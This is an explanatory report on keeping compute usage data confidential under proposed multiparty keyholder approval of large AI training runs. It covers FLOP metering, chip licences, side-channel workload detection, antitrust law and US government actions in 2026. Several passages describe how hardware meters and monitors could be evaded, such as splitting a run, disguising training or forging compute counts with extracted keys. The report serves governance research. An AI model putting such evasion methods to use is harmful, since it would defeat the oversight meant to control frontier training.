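# Keeping compute usage data confidential from the keyholders who approve large AI training runs

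## Metered compute, approval thresholds and keyholders

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some researchers have proposed that a training run of this size should start only after several independent parties, each with its own cryptographic key, approve it. These parties are the keyholders, and the organisation that wants to train the model is the developer. A run needs approval when its computing work exceeds a set amount, the threshold, so that work has to be measured. The measurements are commercially sensitive and sometimes sensitive for national security, and the developer by design does not control the keyholders. How little usage data the keyholders could manage with depends on how the counting and approval would work.

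### Counting the work in a run

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a decimal point. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which some authors write as FLOPS. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) treats the amount of computing work as a rough stand-in for what the finished model may be able to do, and the speed of a cluster as a sign of how well it suits large-scale training.

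Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, present two ways to estimate a run's total. One starts from the hardware:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If a developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s (almost exactly that of Nvidia's widely used H100), then at 40% utilisation the cluster does $50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. That is about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a day, so the run reaches $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 58 days. At 30% utilisation it would take 77 days, so someone who knows only the number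 of chips can misjudge when the run will reach $10^{26}$ FLOP by weeks.

The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its dataset. The usual rule of thumb for a standard language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about $10^{26}$ FLOP. This method requires no access to the chips, but it does require the two sizes, which a developer may guard more closely than the chip count. The estimate is also less reliable for complex architectures, such as those that use only some of their parameters at a time.

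Either way, somebody has to decide which computation belongs to a run. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's rules include the main training phase, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data. For an approval scheme, the sensible definition of a run is all the computation that contributes to one trained model, however many chips or sessions it takes. Otherwise the developer above could stop after 50 days, at about $8.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, load the half-trained model into a new job, and never cross the threshold.

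### Why rules use a compute threshold

Regulators can use compute as a measure before a model is trained, although regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct. Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even its release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three strengths of compute as a measure: fairly authoritative methods of measurement exist, a developer can estimate the figure before the model exists, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to check it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds some physical reasons. Large training runs need large sites, which are hard to hide, and states can withhold chips in a way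 they cannot withhold an algorithm. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The two best-known compute thresholds are the European Union's, at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which a later order revoked in January 2025. Crossing either threshold triggered duties such as reporting and risk assessment, but developers did not need anyone's approval to proceed with a run.

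Compute is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less of it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that training compute doesn't account for how people distribute and use the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only $10^{24}$ in a model that does more computation for each answer. On the 50,000-chip cluster, that would reduce training from 58 days to 14 hours. Both works conclude that a compute threshold can serve as a first filter but should not be used alone. Approval schemes use it in roughly this way, since the threshold determines who needs approval and keyholders can then decide on other grounds.

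In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of enforcement methods for international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that a rule may limit either total computation, in FLOP, or speed, in FLOP/s. The 2023 US order also covered clusters with fast networking and a peak above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. The example cluster peaks at $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, half that limit, but still passes $10^{26}$ FLOP within two months, so a limit on total computation would catch it when the speed limit would not. The choice matters for confidentiality because enforcing a limit on the total requires someone to keep count of what the chips do over time, whereas a cluster's speed can be worked out from its list of equipment.

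### Approval by several keyholders

The scheme uses two cryptographic tools. The first, the digital signature, relies on a pair of numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. The signer's computer uses the private key to calculate a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

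A hash is a fingerprint of a file. A fixed procedure turns a file of any length into a short string, always the same string for the same file, and with a sound procedure nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same result. Nor can anyone feasibly work back from the hash to the file, unless the file is easy to guess. (If a developer publishes the hash of a bare chip count, a rival can hash every plausible count until one matches.)

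The published proposals leave much of the procedure open, but they can be combined roughly as follows. The developer writes a description of the planned run, including the total compute it expects to use, say $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and sends the keyholders a request that includes the hash of this description. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar notice without the keys. Developers would tell their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check that notice before granting access to large-scale compute.

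If a developer doesn't report a large training run, the meters have to detect it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This processor tracks how much computation went into each intermediate result and can block any operation that would take a run past the limit.

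Keyholders who agree to the run sign a licence, a short file that identifies the run by a hash of its description and states how much compute it permits and when it expires. Suppose there are five keyholders and the rules require three signatures. The chips hold all five public keys and start work, or continue past the threshold, once they find three valid signatures on the licence. If the developer edits the description afterwards, its hash no longer matches the licence, so the approval covers only the run the keyholders agreed to.

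*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review, describes one circuit design for the chip's side of the exchange. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and the public keys are stored in permanent memory. Each block generates random numbers, a standard protection against the reuse of an old licence, and counts down an allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. A gentler scheme in the review slows a chip to 1% of its performance once its licence expires.

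The expiry date matters because a keyholder who changes their mind cannot count on sending a stop signal. The owner of the chips controls the chips' connection to the outside world and can block the signal. Petrie and colleagues therefore argue that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires and that the authority declines to renew.

These mechanisms are meant to ensure that no single actor can start a frontier run alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that begin processing a workload only when all parties have signed it. The signatories could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Belfield elsewhere includes the idea in a treaty on advanced chips and calls it "akin to distributing a veto". Petrie and colleagues use the term "operating licence" and leave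 open whether it requires signatures from one government, a majority of a set of governments, or all of them. If any one government can issue the licence, nobody has a veto, and a developer will presumably apply to the most lenient.

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the locks that require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon, as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because a developer waiting for a signature has to pay for an idle cluster, while keeping a warhead locked costs its owner nothing on an ordinary day. At the rental price they used, $5.60 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost about $6.7 million a day. Sastry and colleagues also see a political danger in spreading the power to start a run. It makes rash solo action harder, but it lets anyone with a veto block useful technology. They recommend the idea only for extreme scenarios, if at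 all.

Prior approval is nonetheless fairly common in AI treaty proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include approval by an authority before training, three include licences that the chip itself checks, and only one includes both.

### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built multiparty approval. In an April 2026 review, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. He rated multiparty control of training runs speculative and wrote, "No prototype exists". According to Ansari, a designer would still have to work out how to manage the keys, who selects the signatories, what happens when a signatory does not answer, and how much delay the approval adds.

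The components of such a system are more developed than the system as a whole. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, but its makers designed them for debugging, and Ansari judges them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Proper on-chip metering still needs research and development. One estimate in the review is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

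Later publications do not change this picture much. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) write in *Resourced Authority* that hardware mechanisms "now prototype" this kind of enforcement, but they mostly cite the same design literature that Ansari reviewed. Their own contribution is a mathematical model of signed compute licences for deployed AI agents.

The nearest thing to working equipment controls access to trained models and does not meter compute. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a standard under which a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets set conditions. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on a real H100, although the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence. The model's builder alone sets the conditions,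 so there is no quorum, and the release of the key does not depend on any count of FLOP. An attacker who extracts a chip's key can produce signatures that look the same as those from an intact chip. An approval scheme would share this weakness, because the attacker could sign a false compute count.

### What keyholders need and what the meter holds

Sastry and colleagues recognized the confidentiality problem in their proposal. People voting on a run or deciding whether to veto it must know its relevant features, but some details are sensitive, so the scheme's designers would have to choose very carefully what to share.

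To know whether a run needs approval, keyholders need only one bit of information, whether the run's total compute $F$ is greater than the threshold $T$. But to work out $F$, the meter has to add up readings from every chip over the whole run. If each of the 50,000 chips logged its FLOP count once a minute for 58 days, the record would hold about 4 billion readings. With five more counters per chip, for power, network traffic and so on, it would hold about 25 billion. Developers prefer to keep even the total private. Sastry and colleagues observe that leading laboratories increasingly withhold the amount of compute used for their flagship models.

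Keyholders may well want more than that one bit before they sign, since the size of a run is no evidence that it is safe. But the meter's record of chips and minutes contains little of the other information they might ask for, such as details of security or planned tests.

When a developer asks for approval before a training run, the meter has not yet recorded any of that run's compute, so the total in the request is a forecast. The meter's record is useful later, to check that the approved run stays within its licence and to show that no undeclared run has exceeded the approval threshold. To rule out undeclared runs, the developer has to account for everything else its chips did, including small experiments and the day-to-day running of its products, none of which needed the keyholders' permission.

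## What a usage record reveals about a developer

Cloud companies already keep much of the data that such an accounting would need. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) looked at what these companies hold on customers who rent their chips, partly through six interviews with providers. Billing files list the hardware a customer ordered and the hours used. Monitoring systems log the cluster's power use and network traffic, and some providers also log how busy each machine's processors and memory are. Providers normally don't see the customer's code, training data or settings.

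Heim and colleagues regard most of this information as non-confidential, though they concede that some machine-level readings could expose details of a customer's data. They argue that this information is enough to work out what kind of job a customer is running and how much compute it takes. Even from a record that contains no code or data, a rival could infer a good deal about the developer's scale, its schedule and parts of its methods.

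### Chip count, dates and utilisation

The number of chips shows roughly how much a developer is spending. At the earlier rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips for 58 days cost about $390 million. A developer that bought its chips pays a different amount, but a rival mainly wants the order of magnitude. Two records a year apart would also show how fast the developer is expanding.

Start and stop times reveal a developer's schedule. A start date shows roughly when the developer settled on a design, and a stop date shows when it will have a model to test, and so roughly when it might release one. Successive usage totals also reveal the pace of a run. A cluster that keeps stopping and restarting probably has faulty hardware or a training run that is going badly. How precisely a bill dates these events depends on the contract. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill for on-demand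 machines in periods ranging from a second to an hour, and for reserved machines in periods ranging from a day to several months.

Utilisation is a measure of engineering skill, since better software keeps chips busier. A rival that sees a higher figure than its own learns that better software is possible, but not how to write it.

The utilisation figure also lets a reader estimate total compute closely. At full utilisation, the example cluster could do $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 58 days. A reader who has only the chip count and the dates, and who assumes utilisation between 30% and 50%, would estimate a total between $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That range includes the $10^{26}$ threshold, so a rival could learn a lot about the developer from those two fields while a keyholder still could not determine whether the run needed approval.

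### From total compute to model size and data

The total can also suggest how large the model is and how much data went into it. The starting point is the rule of thumb from the previous section, now written with $C$ for training compute, $N$ for parameters and $D$ for tokens of training data:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The factor of six is the sum of two parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds about four per parameter.

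One equation cannot settle two unknowns, so a rival needs some other link between $N$ and $D$. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind supplied one in a paper on a model called Chinchilla. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data, and found that the best results came at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into the equation gives

$$C \approx 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{10^{26}/120} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{11}$$

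A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would therefore suggest a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of data.

Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, allows a fair test of what a usage record reveals, because Meta published the model's actual figures. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was trained on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. At 40% utilisation, that is about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, from which the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters implies 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The estimate is about a quarter too high for parameters and a third too low for tokens, which is close enough to be useful to a competitor who has only the chip count and the start and end dates.

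The method does much worse on other recent models. The Chinchilla ratio minimises the cost of training, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers train a smaller model for much longer. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Applying the Chinchilla ratio to its training compute, about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, gives an estimate of 77 billion parameters, almost ten times the actual number.

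Mixture-of-experts models also break the link between training compute and model size. They divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The compute then depends on the number of parameters active for each token, and the model may have many more in total. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Applying the Chinchilla ratio to that compute would give 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the true total size and less than a quarter of the data.

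In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. Learning from that token takes about six more. The compute total does not show how much went into this stage or how many attempts the developer discarded.

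The table applies different assumptions to the same $10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion |
| All parameters active, 100 tokens per parameter | 0.41 trillion | 41 trillion |
| As in the first row, but half the compute goes to reinforcement learning | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion, before reinforcement learning |
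| Mixture of experts with the proportions of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 trillion, of which 0.2 trillion active | 82 trillion |

The largest parameter count in the table is nine times the smallest, and the token counts differ by a factor of six. Total compute alone therefore reveals less about a model's design than it did in 2022. It is still a good indicator of the developer's budget, and the other fields in a usage record can narrow the range of possible designs.

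### Operation types, memory, traffic and power

Counts of different operations help show what kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari reports that the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions is a recognised sign of AI work. If the counter also separates number formats, it shows whether the developer trains with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast. Training a large model well in 8 bits takes some skill, so a developer may prefer not to reveal that it has done so.

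A reader with both operation counts and memory readings could probably also estimate how much of the $10^{26}$ FLOP went to ordinary training and how much to reinforcement learning, which the total alone doesn't show. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, explains that a chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while its memory speed limits how fast the model writes an answer. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of writing, while ordinary training involves none.

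The amount of memory in use sets an upper limit on the size of the model. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. A trillion parameters then need 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s. Intermediate results also take up memory, so the model is smaller than this limit.

A log of network traffic volumes may indicate the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, which the compute figure conceals. In large runs, many groups of chips usually each hold a copy of the model, train on different text, and exchange their corrections at the end of every step. The volume of that exchange grows with the total number of parameters, including those that are inactive for most tokens. Traffic into the cluster is a clue to the size of the dataset, since 18 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each,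 take up some 70 terabytes. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already meter data going in and out, and sometimes bill for it.

Power is the least precise of these readings because it does not rise in strict proportion to the work done. The timing of its rises and falls reveals more than its level. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes training steps that repeat about once a second, each with a period of heavy computation and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results. The pace depends on model size, the amount of data per step, how the developer divides the work between chips, and the hardware. A rival could not recover all of these from the pace alone, but could use it to rule out some guesses.

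If the record has to account for every chip, it also reveals information about the developer's products. Suppose it attributes $10^{23}$ FLOP a day to answering users with a model that has 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the model processes about 250 billion input and output tokens a day. A competitor who saw this would learn roughly how much business the developer does, which is irrelevant to whether a training run needs approval.

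### Experiments on single chips and small machines

Several groups have tested what a program can learn from such readings. Much of the discussion goes back to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which released labelled records of 3,430 jobs from an MIT supercomputer with 448 Nvidia V100 chips, a generation long out of date. The records hold seven readings for each chip, including utilisation, memory in use, temperature and power. Programs had to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training. The best program in the original paper got 93% right from one minute of readings. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised this to just over 95% by cutting each job's whole record into equal slices and summarising the readings in each.

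The 95% is the programs' accuracy at recognising a network's design from readings such as heat and power, which matters more for confidentiality than identifying AI training. Ansari cites it as accuracy at the latter, but every labelled job was AI training, so the programs never had to tell it from anything else.

The score probably overstates how well the method works. Weiss and colleagues split the records into training and test sets by chip, so records from the same job could appear in both. The networks were standard ones that the researchers ran themselves, and Heim and colleagues doubt that results from such uniform jobs carry over to a commercial cloud. Picking a network from a list of 26 is also far easier than describing an unknown one. Still, 100 slices per job were enough for 95% accuracy, so taking readings less often would not necessarily hide what kind of network is running.

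Rahman and Tajdari studied a different task, distinguishing training from other work, on much newer hardware. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, some of them on machines with up to eight chips, and took nine routine readings once a second. Their program identified training with 98.2% accuracy, and it worked almost as well with five seconds of readings as with 30. They call the readings "privacy-preserving" because the readings contain no weights, training data or settings. However, five of the nine are among the seven that were enough to identify networks in the MIT data, so the readings protect a model's contents better than its design.

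A sensor on a chip's power cable can do about as well without using the chip's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the supply of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even when the language models were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip's parameter update at the end of a step.

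All of these programs learned from labelled examples of the work they had to recognise. Kimpson, also using one H200, instead trained a program only on declared work, meaning the jobs that the chip's operator says it runs, and the program raised an alarm at anything that looked different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current while the chip idled, processed prompts, generated answers, trained a small language model with 168 million parameters, or did non-AI calculations. The program split the current into five-second windows and compared the pattern in each, regardless of its strength, with the patterns of declared work.

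The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary answers, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI calculations kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, and the program could not detect whether the chip saved the results of training.

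Such a check gives only a yes-or-no answer to a narrow question, but the verifier first has to record every kind of work the developer declares. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the program flagged every window of prompt reading. The recordings also have to span several days, because a short recording from a single session led to alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. A developer with many products would therefore give the verifier a catalogue of what it runs. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recordings can also prevent the check from finding undeclared work, without causing any false alarms. This is one of several limits on using power readings for this purpose.

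### Evidence from whole clusters

Results from one chip are weak evidence about a cluster of 50,000. A meter at the entrance to a building measures the combined power of all the chips inside, which obscures the detail. But chips on the same training run work in step and exchange data in regular patterns, so a cluster produces signals that a single chip doesn't.

Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud have the best evidence from real jobs. They wanted to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers would not share their settings. Their system, LLMPrism, uses network switch logs that show which chip sent data to which, when, how much and for how long. The system never reads the data itself.

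LLMPrism first groups the chips that exchange data, since chips on different jobs don't need to, and combines groups that sit on the same set of machines. It then works out what each link in a job is for. Links between chips that hold successive layers of a model carry transfers that are all the same size, while links between chips that hold copies of the same part carry large amounts of data in transfers of varying size. The pauses between bursts of traffic show where each training step ends.

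One minute of this log from a cluster of 2,880 chips was enough to pick out 19 separate jobs, and the people running them confirmed the result. Jiang and colleagues then tested LLMPrism on five jobs of 1,024 chips each, whose settings they knew. From one minute of data, it correctly identified the purpose of every link it classified. For another job of the same size, it reconstructed a timeline that was within 0.3% of a detailed software log. Jiang and colleagues did not try to estimate the size of the models.

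These jobs used about a fiftieth as many chips as the example cluster has, but the method does not obviously depend on size, and it already runs continuously on the platform. A keyholder who received traffic logs for the whole cluster could probably list the developer's experiments and see how many chips each one used and which ones the developer later repeated at a larger scale. That list might be more useful to a rival laboratory than the total for the main run.

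The evidence from building-level power is weaker because it comes from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a data centre's power use and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training among the other loads on the same meter. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. A log with one reading a minute, like the one in the previous section, could not show that rhythm, although it would still show when a large job started and stopped.

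### Recovering a model's architecture

Security researchers have also tried to reconstruct a model's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) from side channels, which are physical signals that a computer gives off unintentionally while it works. Xiao, Feng and colleagues built ModelSpy, which picks up radio emissions from a graphics chip running a model. On five consumer chips, it separated the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their settings with 94% accuracy. It worked from up to six metres away, even through walls.

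In *Kraken*, Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) target model parameters and extend their attack on chip emissions to language models. Sharing a chip can also leak information. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an experiment in which one user of a shared graphics chip worked out the types and order of the layers in another user's model from small delays as the chip switched between the two users.

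These experiments don't show that anyone can infer the design of a trillion-parameter model from the meter readings of a 50,000-chip cluster. ModelSpy's results come from consumer chips, and developers seldom share a chip with strangers during a large training run. The experiments are more relevant to the choice of meter. A sensor that samples each chip's current millions of times a second, as the one on the H200 did, collects far more data than anyone needs to count FLOP. If the raw signal leaves the building, its owner cannot be sure what someone will be able to extract from it in a few years.

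### Figures that developers keep to themselves

Developers now treat these numbers as secrets, although they did not always. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's parameter count (175 billion), training data (300 billion tokens) and training compute (about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP). Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

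OpenAI's releases of August 2025 show that the secrecy is selective. The company published the parameter count and training time (2.1 million H100-hours) of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Two days later it released GPT-5, its new flagship, with a system card (the document that describes a model's testing and safety) that contained neither figure. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also omits both. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google disclosed that it had trained the models on several groups of its own chips, with 8,960 in each, but not the number of groups or the training time.

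Developers of downloadable models have less to protect, because anyone who has the weights can count the parameters. Meta and DeepSeek also published their token counts and computing time, which is why the examples above could use them.

Some customers keep similar details even from the company whose machines they rent. The operator of the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied could see which machines each customer had rented, but not how many of them a given job used or how the customer had divided the work. The researchers had access to the network switches but could not get customers' settings to check their results against, so they had to use jobs from inside the company.

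A request to keyholders that states a planned total of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would disclose the kind of figure that OpenAI chose to leave out of its public documents on both GPT-4 and GPT-5, though there is a case for making developers publish such figures.

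## Which keyholders could misuse the information, and how

A developer could argue against sharing such figures as follows.

1. To approve a run, keyholders have to see some of the developer's usage data.
2. Some keyholders would gain by using the data for another purpose.
3. That use would harm the developer or discredit the scheme.
4. Developers will therefore refuse to join, or will join and cheat.

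How convincing this argument is depends on who holds the keys. Its last step also assumes that the developer can refuse to take part, which is possible in a voluntary scheme but hard if the law where it operates requires participation. Cheating may be the more serious problem, because a developer with a harmless run would have the same reason to hide it as a developer with a dangerous one. Inspectors who found a hidden run could then conclude little about its safety.

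### A rival company

Most proposals give the keys to states, regulators or auditors, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that some multinational companies would have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A company that knows when a competitor's run will end can bring its own release forward, or sign customers to long contracts first. If it holds a key, it can also delay its signature while the competitor pays for idle chips.

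Two rivals might also both gain at their customers' expense. Suppose each can see that the other plans no run above the threshold for the next six months. Neither has to hurry, and both can keep charging the same prices for their old models without discussing it. Competition law restricts exchanges of sensitive data partly for this reason. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to exchange information can violate it even if the companies never fix a price. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors go further, listing production capacity and future product characteristics among the information whose exchange can be unlawful whatever its effect.

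US companies used to have a fairly clear rule to follow. In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for health care providers that exchanged price and cost data. The agencies would normally not challenge an exchange inside it. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), a law firm's briefing, gives the conditions:

- a third party managed the survey;
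- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it;
- nobody who received the results could identify the source of a particular figure.

An approval request sent directly to a rival would fail all four conditions, since it describes a future run and a single developer supplies 100% of the data. Even an industry-wide total might fail. If five developers accounted for 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of all training compute, the largest would be well over the limit. An exchange outside the zone was not necessarily illegal, but the companies had no assurance that the agencies wouldn't challenge it.

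The FTC applied the same framework to other industries in 2014, according to WilmerHale. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A Justice Department official argued at the time that modern algorithms can extract competitive value even from old or aggregated data. The department said it would judge information exchanges case by case, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so companies can no longer be sure that the old conditions protect them.

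The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In early 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement, including how it should treat data sharing. They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of experts what it should cover. The Justice Department also filed a statement in a lawsuit that accuses turkey producers of exchanging confidential price data through a company called Agri Stats. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, notes that the department took no position on who should win. But the case suggests that competitors can still be sued when they exchange data through a third party.

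A safety motive is not an automatic defence to an antitrust claim either. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption. Some lawyers think the companies already have room to cooperate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing procedures offer varying degrees of protection, and Pillsbury notes that the antitrust agencies have been relaxed about companies sharing technical data on cyber threats. But a planned run's size and timing seem much closer to a business plan than to a threat report.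 The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special legal protection.

A statute that required developers to report to keyholders would put them on firmer legal ground. It would not solve the whole problem, because competition law mainly deals with agreements, and a rival that reads a request and quietly moves its own release date may not have agreed to anything. The simplest protection is to give rivals no key, but it can be hard to say who is a rival. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and Anthropic's main cloud provider. In June 2026, Amazon took a complaint about Anthropic's newest model to the US government.

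### The developer's own government

A government needs a key less than anyone else, since it can usually demand information and stop work under existing law. The US government did some of both in 2026, though with finished models rather than training runs.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order requires measures to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against insider threats. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

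These are roughly the terms a developer would want from a keyholder. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that federal systems full of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

The framework remains secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished it by 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, largely excluding smaller and open-source developers. In the autumn the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework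 prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If one government's terms forbade this and also covered training data, a developer might be unable to answer questions from another country's keyholder.

The government's most forceful action came ten days after the order. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June about a way around the safeguards, and at least five other companies also called. The next afternoon, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. When Anthropic did not, the government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them.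 Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter.

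Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the Commerce Department probably used its power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. The article also mentions speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

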